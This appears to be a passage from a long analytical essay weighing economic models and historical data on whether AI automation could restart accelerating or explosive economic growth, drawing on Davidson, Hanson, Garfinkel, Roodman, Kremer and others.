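Machines have been taking over human work for more than a century, and growth in the richest countries has not risen. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones explain this with a model in which output requires many tasks, none of which can fully replace another. In Davidson's example, if machines make the bread and cheese for sandwiches but a person has to put them together, sandwiches can be made only as fast as that person can assemble them.

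Trammell and Korinek set out a simple version of the model. If *b* is the share of tasks that machines can do, and machines are unlimited, the most that *L* workers can produce is:

*Y* = *L* × (1 − *b*)^(−1 / (1 − *ε*))

Here *ε* is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is below 1. Suppose it is one half. If machines do half the tasks, output can reach at most four times what the same workers would produce without machines. If machines do 90% of the tasks, the limit is a hundred times. As output approaches the limit, more machines add almost nothing, because people still have to do the remaining tasks.

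The ceiling can keep rising if machines keep taking over tasks. If they take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, the ceiling in this example rises by about 2% a year. Automation at a constant rate produces steady growth, which fits the past century, but growth only speeds up if automation does too. Machines might take over half the tasks in one period, then two thirds of the remainder, then three quarters of what was left. Davidson notes that such a sequence could keep growth accelerating without reaching full automation, provided technology also made the machines more productive.

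Erdil and Besiroglu argue that a short burst of automation could also be enough for temporary explosive growth. In the example above, raising the share of automated tasks from half to 90% raises the ceiling 25-fold. If that took ten years and the economy could build machines quickly enough, output would grow by about 38% a year. This assumes that workers move to the remaining tasks immediately, when in fact they would take time. Afterwards, growth would fall back unless machines took over the remaining tasks too.

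Davidson also considers a version of the economy in which partial automation raises capital's share of income. Even if people still do some of the work, growth accelerates once that share is high enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of research. With Davidson's rounded value of 3 for *β*, capital would have to receive more than 75% of income in both production and research, compared with about 40% now. Davidson gives more weight to the version that treats each task as essential, which this one does not.

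*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes another route, in which economic activity produces data that AI systems use to learn more tasks. Capital and labour may be poor substitutes at any given moment, but the range of tasks that machines can do keeps widening as data and capital accumulate. In the model, output becomes infinite at a finite date, even though each extra piece of data is less useful than the last. This result depends on data opening up new tasks indefinitely, so it gives little reason to doubt that a few tasks will always need people.

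Automating research has a weaker effect on growth if people still have to do the work of production, because the condition for acceleration changes from *λ* > *β* × *c* to *λ* > *β*. The estimate for the American economy, with *β* about three times *λ*, easily meets the first condition but clearly fails the second. Trammell and Korinek calculate that automated research would raise long-run growth in technology from a third of the population growth rate to a half. With the population growing by 1% a year, that is a rise from 0.33% to 0.5%.

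Ord derives the same stricter condition for AI systems that improve their own software while computing hardware stays fixed. The effective number of AI researchers is the hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so better software means more researchers. The condition may well hold here, because progress in computing has been much easier to sustain than progress in the economy as a whole. Trammell and Korinek derive a ratio of *λ* to *β* of about 5 for semiconductors, and cite evidence that it is above 1 for AI software. Both figures could be too high if part of the progress in these fields came from discoveries made elsewhere.

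Automated research could still cause a temporary surge. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, according to Trammell and Korinek. That is roughly the number of human researchers in the world, and the stock of chips had been doubling about every ten months. The surge might last long enough for the virtual researchers to work out how to automate everything else, making its effect permanent. Davidson finds this the most convincing reason to expect explosive growth from automated research.

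### What supporters of the view expect

Davidson's 2021 report put the chance of explosive growth this century at over 10%. The estimate combined a chance of over 30% that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time with a chance of over one third that explosive growth would follow if it did.

These figures were deliberately low, and an appendix gives Davidson's best guesses. Davidson put the chance of a "virtual worker", an AI that can do any job a person can do remotely, at about 45% by 2080. He gave an 80% chance that human-level AI robots would tend to cause explosive growth, and a 75% chance that no unforeseen obstacle would prevent it. Multiplying the last two gives about a 60% chance of explosive growth if the AI arrives, and including the first gives about 30% overall. Erdil and Besiroglu describe the 30% as conditional on advanced AI, but in the appendix it is the overall figure.

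In the appendix, Davidson also gives a 40% chance that growth in income per person would stay near or below the bottom of its recent range for the rest of the century. Davidson therefore thought in 2021 that stagnation was somewhat more likely than explosive growth, but added that on another day the figure for explosive growth might have been as low as 15% or as high as 60%.

Supporters of this view have recently focused on how fast an automated economy could grow. *The industrial explosion* describes three stages. First, AI systems direct human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and the robot factories could copy themselves about once a year with current physical technology. In the last stage, very small machines build things with atomic precision. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation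 published in January 2026, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week. They also argue that the case for self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software, which has been the focus of most discussion of runaway AI progress.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses standard data on American industry to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year, a rate close to that of the robot factories. Growth of about 100% a year is far above the threshold for explosive growth, but the estimate applies to an economy that is already automated.

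In a 2023 review, Erdil and Besiroglu weighed three arguments for explosive growth against nine objections, including regulation and energy shortages. They concluded that the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century were about even. They found many of the objections vague about how much growth they would prevent, but cautioned that the growth models were being applied well beyond the conditions in which economists had tested them.

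By April 2025 they sounded more confident about growth. The Dwarkesh Podcast introduced them as convinced that the economy would come to double every year or two. They didn't expect the necessary AI until 2045 or later, and they doubted that AI systems improving each other would produce a sudden leap in ability. Someone can therefore believe in the restored loop without expecting it soon. By then they had also founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they had a commercial interest in the forecast.

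Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that if AI systems could do everything people do to advance science and technology, "you could get that feedback loop back". He later discussed the wider argument again on Clearer Thinking's *The most important century* (2025).

The agreement among these writers is less independent than it looks. Karnofsky prompted Davidson's report. Open Philanthropy published the report and supported Erdil and Besiroglu's review, and Binder works for the same organisation, now called Coefficient Giving. Carl Shulman, another supporter of the view, commented on drafts of both the report and the review. Trammell and Korinek also reviewed Davidson's drafts, but their own paper gives no probabilities and rests on models from across academic economics. Those models are the strongest independent support for the claim that full automation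 would speed up growth, and they don't depend on what happened in the distant past.

Karnofsky makes a similar point in *A note on historical economic growth*, published on Cold Takes. If better data showed that growth came in separate modes with little acceleration within each, the theoretical case for explosive growth would remain but lose the support of the historical record. He would still expect a good chance of explosive growth this century, because the world would have changed modes before and could do so again.

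## The case that AI would begin a new growth regime

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) treated hunting, farming and industry as growth modes, each with a constant growth rate. On this view, growth accelerates only while a faster mode is taking over from a slower one. Once a mode has taken over, it keeps growing at its own rate, so the steady growth of the past century can be explained without assuming that a feedback loop broke.

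Hanson drafted the paper in 1998 and revised it several times, and the fitted figures here come from the version of 3 May 2000. That version uses 54 estimates of world product since 2 million BCE, measured as the number of people the output could have kept alive at subsistence. Most come from the economic historian Brad De Long. Only two are earlier than 10,000 BCE, with about 10,000 people in 2 million BCE and about half a million in 750,000 BCE. Two estimates can't show whether growth in the hunting era was steady, so the constant rate in that era is largely an assumption.

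### Hanson's two models

The simpler model adds exponentials together:

*Y* = *k*₁ × 2^(*t* / *D*₁) + *k*₂ × 2^(*t* / *D*₂) + ...

Each term represents one mode, with a starting size *k* and a doubling time *D*. The fast modes start out tiny. The overall growth rate is the average of the modes' growth rates, weighted by their sizes, so it stays close to the slow rate until a fast mode becomes a noticeable part of the total.

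With four terms, the average error is 1.8%. One term doubles every 58 years, and Hanson struggles to match it to any known way of life. It seems to be there only because the change from farming to industry was too gradual for a simple sum to fit.

The other model lets each transition be gradual or abrupt. If *x* is the contribution of the old mode and *y* that of the new one, output is:

*Y* = (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

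Economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) combination. When *a* is 1, it is the plain sum again. The larger *a* is, the more abruptly growth switches to the faster mode. Values above 1 mean the modes are substitutes, as farming and hunting were when they competed for the same land and labour. Values below 1 mean they complement each other, as when better farming freed workers for industry and industry supplied farmers with better technology.

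The value of *a* implies a length for the transition. The number of years in which the new mode's weight in the growth rate rises from 10% to 90% is about:

4.4 / (*a* × the difference between the two modes' growth rates)

Growth rates are written as fractions, so 5% is 0.05. For farming, the fitted *a* is 2.4, and the transition takes about 2,400 years, or roughly 1% of the time output took to double under hunting. For industry, *a* is 0.094, and the transition takes about 430 years, with its midpoint in 2020.

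| Mode | Doubling time, sum | Became largest, sum | Doubling time, CES | Became largest, CES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | – | 224,000 years | – |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Unidentified | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson prefers the CES model, which has an average error of 1.7%. In the abstract of a later version, he keeps both models and adds that each growth mode multiplied world product by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times as fast as the one before.

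The best hyperbola has an average error of 10% and reaches infinity in 2004. Hanson's growth-mode models fit the data much more closely, but the comparison favors them because each has eight adjustable parameters and a hyperbola has three. Their errors are also much smaller than the uncertainty in the data, which Roodman puts at 100% either way for 10,000 BCE. A curve that passes within 2% of such rough estimates is partly fitting the errors in them.

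A harder test is to forecast the 20th century using only data up to 1900. The sum of exponentials predicts that world product would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. The CES model predicts only 22-fold growth because it puts the industrial transition 40 years too late, but its estimate of industry's doubling time is 6.4 years, almost the same as the 6.3 years it gives with the full data. Hanson concludes that the models estimate speeds better than dates.

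Hanson's models have done worse since 2000. World product doubled between 2000 and 2019, according to Roodman, whereas the sum of exponentials implies growth by a factor of about 2.4 and the CES model by about 2.7. In the CES model, growth should have been about 5.7% in 2019 and still climbing towards 11.6% a year, a doubling time of 6.3 years. The world economy has never come near that rate. The hyperbola's figure for 2019, about 7%, is further off, but its supporters can blame falling fertility. Hanson's models include no comparable factor that could explain their error. In a comment on Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the AI researcher Paul Christiano similarly notes that the recent slowdown is unexpected under the series of exponentials too.

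### How a small sector takes over

At any time, some parts of an economy are growing much faster than the whole. Hanson observes that they almost always slow down once the size of the surrounding economy limits them. Very rarely, one of them changes the economy so thoroughly that it can keep growing at the same rate, and the whole economy then speeds up to match.

Suppose 99% of an economy grows at 3% a year and the remaining 1% doubles every year.

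| Year | Old sector | New sector | New sector's share | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 1% | 4% |
| 2 | 105 | 4 | 4% | 7% |
| 4 | 111 | 16 | 13% | 15% |
| 6 | 118 | 64 | 35% | 37% |
| 8 | 125 | 256 | 67% | 68% |
| 10 | 133 | 1,024 | 89% | 89% |

Each sector grows at a constant rate, yet total growth passes 30% within six years. Ten years before the table begins, the new sector would have added about a thousandth of a percentage point to growth, too little to notice in the national accounts. Steady growth today is therefore weak evidence against a jump in growth a decade or two from now.

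The table assumes that the sectors add together, in which case the new sector's weight takes under seven years to rise from 10% to 90%. The rise would take about 70 years if the sectors complemented each other as strongly as farming and industry do in Hanson's fit, and under three years if they combined as farming and hunting do. So the speed of the change depends on whether the new sector needs the old one. An AI sector that still needed people for essential tasks would be a complement, and growth would rise slowly even if the number of AI systems doubled every year.

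Hanson's simplest explanation for why faster growth did not start earlier is that a new growth mode may be unable to begin until the economy is large or dense enough, or until some technology is good enough. In another version, the number of chances to discover a new mode is proportional to the size of the economy. Either way, the economy grows at a constant rate for a long time and then jumps to a faster one.

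The theory also suggests that a new growth mode starts as a small process already growing at about the rate the whole economy will later reach. Hanson finds a candidate in science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world product was still taking about a century to double. The number of American engineers doubled every 10 years and the number of important discoveries every 20. Hanson infers, though "only weakly", that what was new about industry was a network of specialists who shared knowledge by subject, whereas people had earlier passed seeds and tools from neighbour to neighbour. The choice of measure is very flexible, since doubling times within science range from 10 to 20 years and someone could have picked other activities altogether.

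### Why AI is the usual candidate

Computing now looks much as science did in 1750. In 2000, Hanson pointed out that computer hardware had been improving for decades with a doubling time of one to two years, while the world economy took about 15 years to double. The economy did not grow as fast as computing improved because computers still needed people to make them useful. If computers could replace most human labour, this limit would disappear.

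In a separate paper, Hanson modelled economic growth with and without machine intelligence. A reader's comment under Hanson's *Testing My Growth Model* gives the paper's main numbers. Machine intelligence raises the growth of world product from 4.3% to 45% a year, which shortens its doubling time from 16 years to 18 months. Growth jumps for the same reason it does when AI is treated as a form of capital, and the result doesn't depend on any pattern from prehistory. The historical pattern points to a much larger jump, with a doubling time of weeks or days, so the economic model supports a new growth mode but not the speed Hanson infers from the past.

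Few other technologies could plausibly start a new growth regime. A new regime needs something that grows quickly, can keep doing so, and can spread through most of the economy. Cheap energy or better medicine would make people richer, but people would still do the work and the research. Even if something else caused a jump in growth, AI would probably follow soon, because an economy growing ten times as fast would complete decades' worth of computing and research in a few years.

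In 1400, industry wasn't growing noticeably faster than anything else, so an observer looking for the fastest-growing sector would not have picked it as the next growth mode. The mode after industry could likewise come from something that is now too small to attract attention, rather than from AI. Rapid growth in AI would not be enough to show that it has started a new mode, since by Hanson's own account most fast-growing sectors slow down before they dominate.

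### The switch away from land

Economists have written about a dozen models of the major transitions in history, most of them about the industrial revolution. Roodman notes that they typically contain two kinds of production, such as farming and manufacturing. In a well-known example from 2002, Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott model a switch from production that depends on land to production that doesn't.

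A simplified version without capital shows how it works. On farms, population growth keeps wages at subsistence, as in Kremer's model. Anyone may also use an industrial method that needs no land, but at first nobody does because it would pay less than subsistence. If it would initially pay a tenth of the subsistence wage and improves by 1.5% a year, it takes about 155 years to become worth using and has no effect on output until then. Once it pays more than farming, workers switch to it. Doubling the number of workers now doubles output, so population growth no longer holds wages down, and they rise by 1.5% a year.

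In this model, the two methods improve at constant rates however many people there are, and the economy speeds up only because it changes from one to the other. Growth in income per person rises from zero to a new constant rate, as the new-regime view requires.

By the same reasoning, AI workers could remove the need for human labour, as industry removed the need for land. Firms would switch when an AI worker became cheaper than a person. Before then, the technology could improve for a long time with little effect on output. Hansen and Prescott assume both rates of improvement, so their model can show how a switch raises growth, but not how fast the economy would grow in a new regime. Estimating that rate for AI requires evidence about the technology itself.

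### The Industrial Revolution as a possible one-off

A person can accept that growth jumped around 1800 without expecting another jump. Garfinkel contrasts two accounts of the Industrial Revolution. Under "stable dynamics", the same process had been speeding up growth since farming began. Under a "phase transition", growth went from slow to fast because some barrier fell or a new feedback loop started. Garfinkel leans towards the phase transition, although he considers the data too poor to settle the matter. He concludes that history gives less reason to expect explosive growth than people often suppose.

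He finds that most prominent economic historians also favour some kind of phase transition. In Robert Allen's account, expanding trade raised wages in England, where coal was unusually cheap. This made it profitable for employers there to replace workers with coal-burning machines that would have been unprofitable elsewhere. Manufacturing and trade also made more people literate and numerate. Together these conditions led to organised research, which kept growth going after the gains from trade had run out.

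The switch to fossil fuels is another reason to think the economy changed in kind. Before coal, almost all the energy for making and moving things came from plants, which people ate, fed to animals or burned. Wind and water helped, but nobody could store their energy or send it far. Relying on these sources loosely limited output per person until fossil fuels lifted the limit.

Garfinkel also points out that the change was local. China had something like 30 times as many people as Britain and a comparable level of technology, yet Britain produced a hugely disproportionate share of the key inventions. South Korea's growth rate may have been about ten times North Korea's for much of their history, for reasons that have little to do with population size. If bad institutions can hold back growth that much today, similar barriers could have held back every country before 1800. Kremer's argument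 that ideas spread across the connected world weakens the comparison with China, but it doesn't explain why the change began in one small region.

Garfinkel doubts that there will be an explosion, but he thinks that if growth really has jumped twice, a simple extrapolation should give a better than even chance of at least one more jump. He also suspects that growth within each era was less regular than Hanson's exponentials, and that something in each era limited how high it could go. On this view, AI would begin a new regime only if it lifted whatever limits growth today, and the new rate would depend on the next limit.

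### Productivity that rises in straight lines

More recent research questions whether even modern growth is exponential. It concerns total factor productivity, which The Roots of Progress' *Is growth linear, not exponential?* describes as a technology multiplier that makes capital and labour more productive. Economists calculate it as the output growth left over after accounting for growth in capital and labour.

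*Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) compares two descriptions of productivity growth. In the usual one, productivity rises by a constant percentage each year. In the additive one, it rises by a constant amount, so percentage growth slows even though the yearly gains don't shrink. If American productivity in 1947 is set to 1, it has since risen by about 0.025 a year. That was growth of 2.5% at the start, 1.25% once productivity had doubled, and 1% after 60 years.

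They tested this by forecasting productivity ten years ahead at successive dates from 1890 to 2022, estimating the trend only from data up to each date. They began with a 90% weight on the exponential model. The evidence was inconclusive until the 1960s, then shifted so far towards the additive model that its weight ended close to 100%. The additive model's average squared forecasting error for the United States was less than half that of the exponential model, and its errors were smaller in 22 of 23 countries. Productivity in South Korea and Taiwan rose in nearly straight lines even during their economic miracles. The evidence from China was ambiguous because productivity there hardly grew before 1980 and then rose quickly.

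In the American data, the yearly gain jumped in the 1930s from about 0.02 to about 0.07, with productivity in 1890 set to 1. The result holds even when Jones and colleagues let the exponential model change its growth rate twice and the additive model change its yearly gain only once.

This makes the finding a form of the new-regime view. The first version of *Additive Growth* (Philippon 2022) already described past productivity as a series of straight lines. The later version (Philippon 2023) places the breaks between them around 1650, 1830 and 1930, using Britain as the most advanced economy before 1930 and the United States after it. In the table, productivity in 1930 is set to 1, and the growth rates are calculated from the yearly gains.

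| Period | Gain each year | Growth rate at the start | Growth rate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1650 to 1830 | 0.001 | 0.35% | 0.2% |
| 1830 to 1930 | 0.005 | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 1930 to 2020 | 0.042 | 4.2% | 0.9% |

The growth rate jumps at each break and then fades, whereas a mode in Hanson's models keeps the same growth rate. Philippon links the breaks to general purpose technologies, which spread through most of the economy, as electricity did. Inventors had developed electric power and the internal combustion engine decades before 1930, but productivity began rising faster only when industry used them on a large scale.

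The older breaks rest on weak data. For the years before 1890, Philippon had to estimate productivity from British income per person, using what he calls "heroic assumptions", and longer working hours might explain part of the rise after 1650. The series also switches from British to American data exactly at the last break, which exaggerates it. The yearly gain rises ninefold in the combined series, but about three and a half times in the American data alone.

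If AI caused a break of a similar size, productivity growth would rise from about 0.9% a year to between 3% and 8%, then start to decline. That would be extraordinary by modern standards but well below explosive growth, even with the extra capital that higher productivity brings.

But additive growth in the past doesn't show that growth would stay additive with AI. Kremer's general equation for technology also produces a straight line if *β* is 1 and the number of researchers is constant. If the number of AI researchers grew, the yearly gain would grow too. Research effort in the United States has risen many times over since the 1930s without raising the yearly gain. This suggests either that research has become harder still or that official figures for research miss most of what matters. Jones and colleagues say that their model doesn't solve this puzzle. While it remains unsolved, a supporter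 of the restored loop can accept that past growth was additive and still expect AI workers to increase the yearly gain.

### Whether regimes explain anything

Critics commonly object that growth modes describe the past without explaining it. Roodman points out that Hanson's sum of exponentials, taken literally, means that the beginnings of every economic revolution were already present 2 million years ago and took different lengths of time to become visible. Growth in the model depends on the date and on starting sizes chosen to fit the data. The ideas feedback loop, by contrast, explains how the economy's present state determines what happens next. In a comment on Garfinkel's essay, Roodman adds that he has seen no similarly simple theory that produces growth in episodes.

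The complaint is fair about Hanson's equations but less fair about the view as a whole. Hansen and Prescott explain why people change methods when they do, and Allen explains why the change began in England. But each covers only one transition, and nobody has a theory that also covers the move from hunting to farming and predicts the speed of the regime after industry.

In the same discussion, Christiano also objects that the more causes a historian gives for the Industrial Revolution, the less reason there is to expect a sudden jump, because many separate causes would normally arrive at different times and produce a smooth rise. Garfinkel replies that the causes may not be separate, since one can set off another. In Allen's account, for example, trade raised wages, higher wages encouraged mechanization, and machines eventually supported research.

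The smooth feedback loop does not fit the same period well. When Roodman's model uses only data from 10,000 BCE to 1700, it gives about a 10% chance of output being as high as in 1820. Roodman therefore accepts in the comments on Garfinkel's essay that accelerations "may be best seen as episodic". One surprise at the 10% level is weak evidence, but it comes from the person who did the most to test the hyperbola properly with statistics.

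Stuart Armstrong objects to using Hanson's pattern for forecasting. His test, described in LessWrong's *Counterfactual resiliency*, is whether plausible changes to history would alter a model's prediction without altering the event it predicts. A different climate or better wild crops could have moved the start of farming by thousands of years, which would have changed Hanson's forecast without making AI any easier or harder to build. This is a good reason to distrust precise dates and speeds taken from two past transitions. It doesn't weaken the argument that a fast sector can take over a slow economy, because that argument doesn't depend on when farming began.

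Hanson has tried to test the pattern against prehistory. If farming arrived as industry did, growth should have sped up smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until about 5,000 years ago, with no separate revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago. Archaeologists have since found stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than they expected, and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with objects typical of much later villages. These finds are evidence against a sudden revolution 50,000 years ago, but they are not evidence for growth modes over the ideas feedback loop, because a smooth loop would also produce gradual change. They also fit badly with Hanson's own CES model, in which most of the change from hunting to farming takes about 2,400 years.

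### An endless series of regimes

The two views are most alike if more than one new regime is still to come. Suppose the economy doubles eight times in each regime, and each regime's doubling time is a hundredth of the one before. A regime in which the economy doubles every ten years lasts 80 years. The next lasts about ten months, the one after that three days, and the one after that 42 minutes. However many regimes the series contains, it ends in less than 81 years. Roodman concludes from Hanson's approach that although growth within each regime is exponential, growth across an endless series of them is superexponential and reaches infinity at a finite date, as a hyperbola does.

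We can even work out which hyperbola the steps follow. In Hanson's CES model, output doubles about 16.5 times over the hunting and farming eras, and the growth rate doubles about 15 times at the two transitions that end them. That corresponds to a scale exponent *B* of about 0.9, close to the value of 1 in Kremer's simple model and above Roodman's estimate of 0.55.

Hanson's suggestion about how modes begin could explain the resemblance. If the chance of discovering a new mode each year is proportional to the size of the economy, a fast-growing economy spends less time at each size and has fewer chances to discover one. It therefore gets larger before the next mode begins, and its size at that point is roughly proportional to its growth rate. The farming economy grew about 246 times as fast as the hunting economy, so output should have risen about 246-fold during the farming era. In the CES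 model it rises about 190-fold. This is only one comparison, so the match may be luck. Under this explanation, a larger economy finds better ways to grow, as it does in the ideas feedback loop, but the discoveries are rarer and bigger.

Hanson argues only that a world that has changed growth modes before might do so once more, not that such changes will continue forever. He expects a much faster economy to reach physical limits within a few decades. With a finite number of modes, growth eventually settles at the rate of the fastest one, and output never becomes infinite.

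The views still differ on how the size of the economy affects growth. If every sector doubled in size at once, the growth rate would stay the same in Hanson's sum of exponentials, because it depends only on the mix of old and new sectors, but it would rise in the ideas feedback loop, because twice as many researchers would be sharing their discoveries. Growth would rise quickly on either view while AI was taking over the economy, so we could tell the two apart only after the takeover.

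## Whether history shows one loop broken by falling fertility

Supporters of the restored-loop view say that one mechanism made growth accelerate for thousands of years, and that it stopped working when richer people began to have fewer children. But growth may not have accelerated much before 1500, or something other than fertility may have ended the acceleration. In either case, AI workers might still speed up growth, but it would be harder to call that a return to an old pattern.

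### How little the ancient figures show

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel tested the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the world economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. He found very little support for it, mainly because the early figures are close to guesswork. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE all come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

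Other sources give similar numbers, but this is weak confirmation. Roodman notes that published estimates of world population rarely differ by more than 30%, because researchers copied and adjusted one another's figures. The estimates of income per person used to calculate gross world product (GWP) are weaker still. For most dates before 1500, Roodman assumed that income per person rose and fell with population. Average income in Europe probably rose after the Black Death, but in his series world income per person falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400.

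Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, agrees that the population figures between the year 1 and 1500 are extremely noisy. Small errors matter a lot because growth compounds over long periods. If population grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700, the same growth rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it about 13,000-fold, from 4 million people to 52 billion. That didn't happen, so growth must have accelerated at some point.

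But part of the fivefold rise came after 1500, when everyone agrees that growth was speeding up. If population only doubled between the year 1 and 1500, growth at the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it by a hundred. A starting population of 2 million instead of 4 million, which is within the margin of error, would then have reached 200 million by the year 1, close to the usual estimates. The growth rate could therefore have been constant from the beginning of farming until 1500.

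Statistical tests don't settle the matter either. When Garfinkel fitted the growth equation to population figures up to 1700, the scale exponent *B* came out between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range excludes Kremer's value of 1, which Garfinkel set out to test. It includes zero, which would mean exponential growth, but it also reaches roughly the value Roodman finds for population. The result therefore rules out Kremer's exponent but not the loop, because any value above zero makes growth accelerate.

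Garfinkel also looked at archaeological evidence that economists had not used before. Archaeologists can estimate how a region's population changed by counting radiocarbon-dated remains from each period. These counts often show a burst of growth sometime between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, which the archaeologists typically link to the start of intensive farming in that region. This pattern looks more like a series of local jumps than one long acceleration.

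Christiano doesn't trust the radiocarbon counts, because people who change how they live also change what they leave behind. He also says that the bursts come at different times in different places, and that a smooth but random growth process would also produce curves that someone could split into a slow half and a fast half. Garfinkel partly agrees. He thinks there is about a one in three chance that the counts are almost useless for this question, and he isn't sure whether "intensive" farming means anything more than farming that was followed by a population boom.

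They still disagree about what to believe when the data are this poor. Christiano thinks that continuously rising growth, with random ups and downs, is a simpler hypothesis than three exponentials joined by two jumps. The exponential hypothesis has more numbers to adjust, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. But it fits badly after 1500, where the figures are more reliable and show growth rising century after century.

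Garfinkel answers that a single transition lasting several hundred years would produce the same rise. He also points to the unusual arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas at the start of that period, which helped Old World populations surge. The later figures are also uncertain, since even in the 1970s estimates of China's then-current population differed by as much as 15%.

In practice this leaves one acceleration that both of them accept, from about 1500 to the twentieth century. A single acceleration is compatible with both an old loop that had finally become fast enough to notice and a slow step from one regime to another. Christiano concludes from history that "maybe, maybe not" is the answer to whether there will be another acceleration. He considers this an important correction for anyone who assumes that the future will resemble the recent past.

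Garfinkel separately suspects, from some reading on the history of agriculture, that Kremer's model exaggerates the role of new ideas before modern times. Farmers also produced more by clearing land, acquiring draft animals and planting crops that had spread from elsewhere. Clearing land is not invention, but the spread of better crops is harder to classify, since technology in Kremer's model includes anything that lets the same land feed more people.

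### Five regions that lost contact

Since the world has only one history, Kremer looked for places that had developed separately. Five regions lost contact with one another about 12,000 years ago, when the last ice age ended. They were the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, which lies between Tasmania and the Australian mainland. If more people produce more ideas, the regions with the most people at the start should have had the best technology when contact resumed.

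In Kremer's account, quoted in Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic*, the order of five regions by technology in 1500 exactly matched their order by initial population. With five regions, an exact match would happen by chance once in 120 times. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, which had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians were hunters and gatherers, and Tasmanians lacked even some mainland tools, such as boomerangs and bone needles. On Flinders Island, the smallest of the five, the society had died out.

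The regions differed in more than population, so the comparison is only suggestive. Davidson notes that Eurasia seems to have started with more plants and animals suitable for farming than Australia, which might be enough to explain why Australians didn't take up farming. Larger landmasses tend to have both more people and more useful species, and five cases are too few to separate the effects of the two.

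The regions also differed in how isolated they were. Discover's *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude* describes the Americas and Australia as only partly isolated from Asia, whereas Tasmania went 10,000 years without outside contact, the longest isolation on record. The effect of isolation is partly consistent with Kremer's model, in which a society that can't borrow ideas must rely on its own inventors. But if some regions received more ideas from outside than others, the ranking partly reflects contact rather than each region's own population size.

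Tasmania's first settlers arrived by land 34,000 years ago with sophisticated tools, but by the eighteenth century their descendants hunted with rocks and crude clubs, according to Per Square Mile's *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes* (2012). The anthropologist Joseph Henrich used a mathematical model to argue that the population, about 4,000 in the eighteenth century, had at some point become too small to pass complex skills from one generation to the next.

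Tasmanians may have fallen behind by losing skills as well as by inventing more slowly. Population still matters in Henrich's explanation, which resembles the wearing-out term in Roodman's equation. But even if preserving skills requires a minimum population, we can infer little from that about whether growth from 400 million people to 800 million speeds up invention.

Even without these problems, the comparison would support only the claim that more people produce more ideas. It couldn't show whether growth accelerated smoothly, because Eurasia should also have come first if, as Hanson suggests, larger populations are more likely to stumble on a new growth mode.

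### When growth departed from Roodman's model

Roodman checked his model by calculating where each observation fell within the range of outcomes the model predicted from the previous observation. An observation at the 50th percentile matches the median prediction. If the model is right, the percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100 and follow no pattern over time.

In Roodman's preferred version, the spread of the percentiles passes a standard test of evenness, although he warns that this may only be because there are few observations. The percentiles climb steadily through 1820, 1870 and 1913, then fall at every observation from 1960 onwards. This pattern became stronger when Roodman predicted each observation using only earlier data. The versions with yearly data after 1950 fail the tests for both evenness and independence.

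Davidson reports that world output in 1980 was between the 40th and 50th percentiles of the model's predictions, and that in 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2019 it was between the 20th and 30th. No single one of these results is unusual. Four in a row below the 30th percentile would happen less than 1% of the time if they were independent, but slow decades tend to follow slow decades, a pattern the model ignores. Davidson considers the recent figures only a moderate reason to distrust the model.

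Growth after 1960 was slower than Roodman's equation predicts, which fits the restored-loop view because the equation leaves out the fall in fertility. The fast growth of the nineteenth century is harder for that view to explain. Falling fertility can't explain why output grew faster than the loop predicted, so something else must have changed at about that time. Jones's model, for example, adds a rise in the share of people doing research.

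The departure is larger in the richest countries. Roodman also fitted the model to income per person in France, which he used to represent the technological frontier. Every observation after 1870 fell below the middle of the predicted range, and most were between the 20th and 35th percentiles. This version also fits ancient history very badly. Half of its simulations starting in 10,000 BCE reach infinite income by 6600 BCE. The loop's supporters can reply that population growth kept incomes low for most of history, so we shouldn't expect income per person to follow a hyperbola. But this means the good long-run fit comes mainly from the population figures.

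Davidson compares the recent slowdown with two earlier pauses and finds weak evidence that it has a systematic cause rather than being just another pause. Between 200 BCE and 1000 CE, growth was slower than in the previous thousand years, and the economy grew by a factor of 1.7. Between 1200 and 1400 it didn't grow at all. These pauses lasted longer in years than the current slowdown, but they ended before the economy had doubled. Since 1970 the economy has grown more than fivefold without accelerating, and the richest economies have grown at least tenfold since about 1900.

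Two systematic changes therefore seem to have occurred, one that raised growth and one that held it back. Karnofsky suggests on Cold Takes that perfect data might show smooth acceleration in some periods and distinct growth modes in others. A loop that ran at the same strength from 10,000 BCE until fertility fell is hard to reconcile with the nineteenth century.

### Whether the loop was strong enough

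For the loop to accelerate growth in Kremer's general model, *λ* must also be greater than *β* times land's share of output, *c*. The table tests this condition for two land shares. The first two rows use Bloom and colleagues' estimate of *β* for the United States. The others recalculate *β* from the same American trends, assuming that researchers duplicate so much of one another's work that *λ* is only 0.5.

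| *λ* | *β* | Land's share, *c* | *β* × *c* | Does growth accelerate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
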